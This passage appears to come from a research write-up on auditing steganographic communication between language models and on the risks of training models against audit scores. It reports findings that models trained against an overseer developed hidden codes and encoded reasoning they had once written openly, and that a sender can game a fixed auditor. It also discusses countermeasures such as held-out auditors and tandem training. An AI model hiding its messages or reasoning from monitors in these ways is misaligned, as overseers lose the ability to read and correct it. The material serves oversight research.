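The audit result should not be used to train the sender. If training rewards a low steganographic gap, the sender can earn the reward by stating everything openly, which is the aim, but also by leaving out useful information or finding wording that this one auditor understands and people don't. In the last case, the auditor has become another receiver, and a low gap no longer shows that outside readers can understand the messages.

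Penalizing suspicious text also risks producing hidden codes. Anwar and colleagues cite work by Mathew and colleagues in which hidden communication emerged when language models were trained against an overseer. In a study by Skaf and colleagues, penalties on reasoning likewise led models to encode what they had previously written openly.

Some uses of an audit score in training look more promising. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to reduce the gap on the coin-flip reasoning without changing the receiver's answers. The paraphraser almost eliminated the gap by making the text more useful to the outside reader, while keeping it as useful to the receiver as before. But it trained against a fixed reader, so it could have adapted to that reader's quirks, just as a sender can adapt to a frozen receiver. Confirming the result would require testing the text on a reader that took no part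 in the training.

In tandem training, a method by West and colleagues, a frozen, weaker model writes some of the words in a stronger model's reasoning during training. The stronger model therefore has to reason in a form that the weaker one can continue. Tandem training lowered the stronger model's performance, though it still did better than the weaker model.

Developers who want to train on an audit score could use one group of auditors for training and keep another group separate. If the training auditors report steady improvement while the separate ones don't, the sender has probably adapted to the training auditors. Choosing between finished models by audit score is also a form of feedback, but it provides far less information than scoring every message. Picking the best of 16 training runs uses at most 4 bits of information from the audit.
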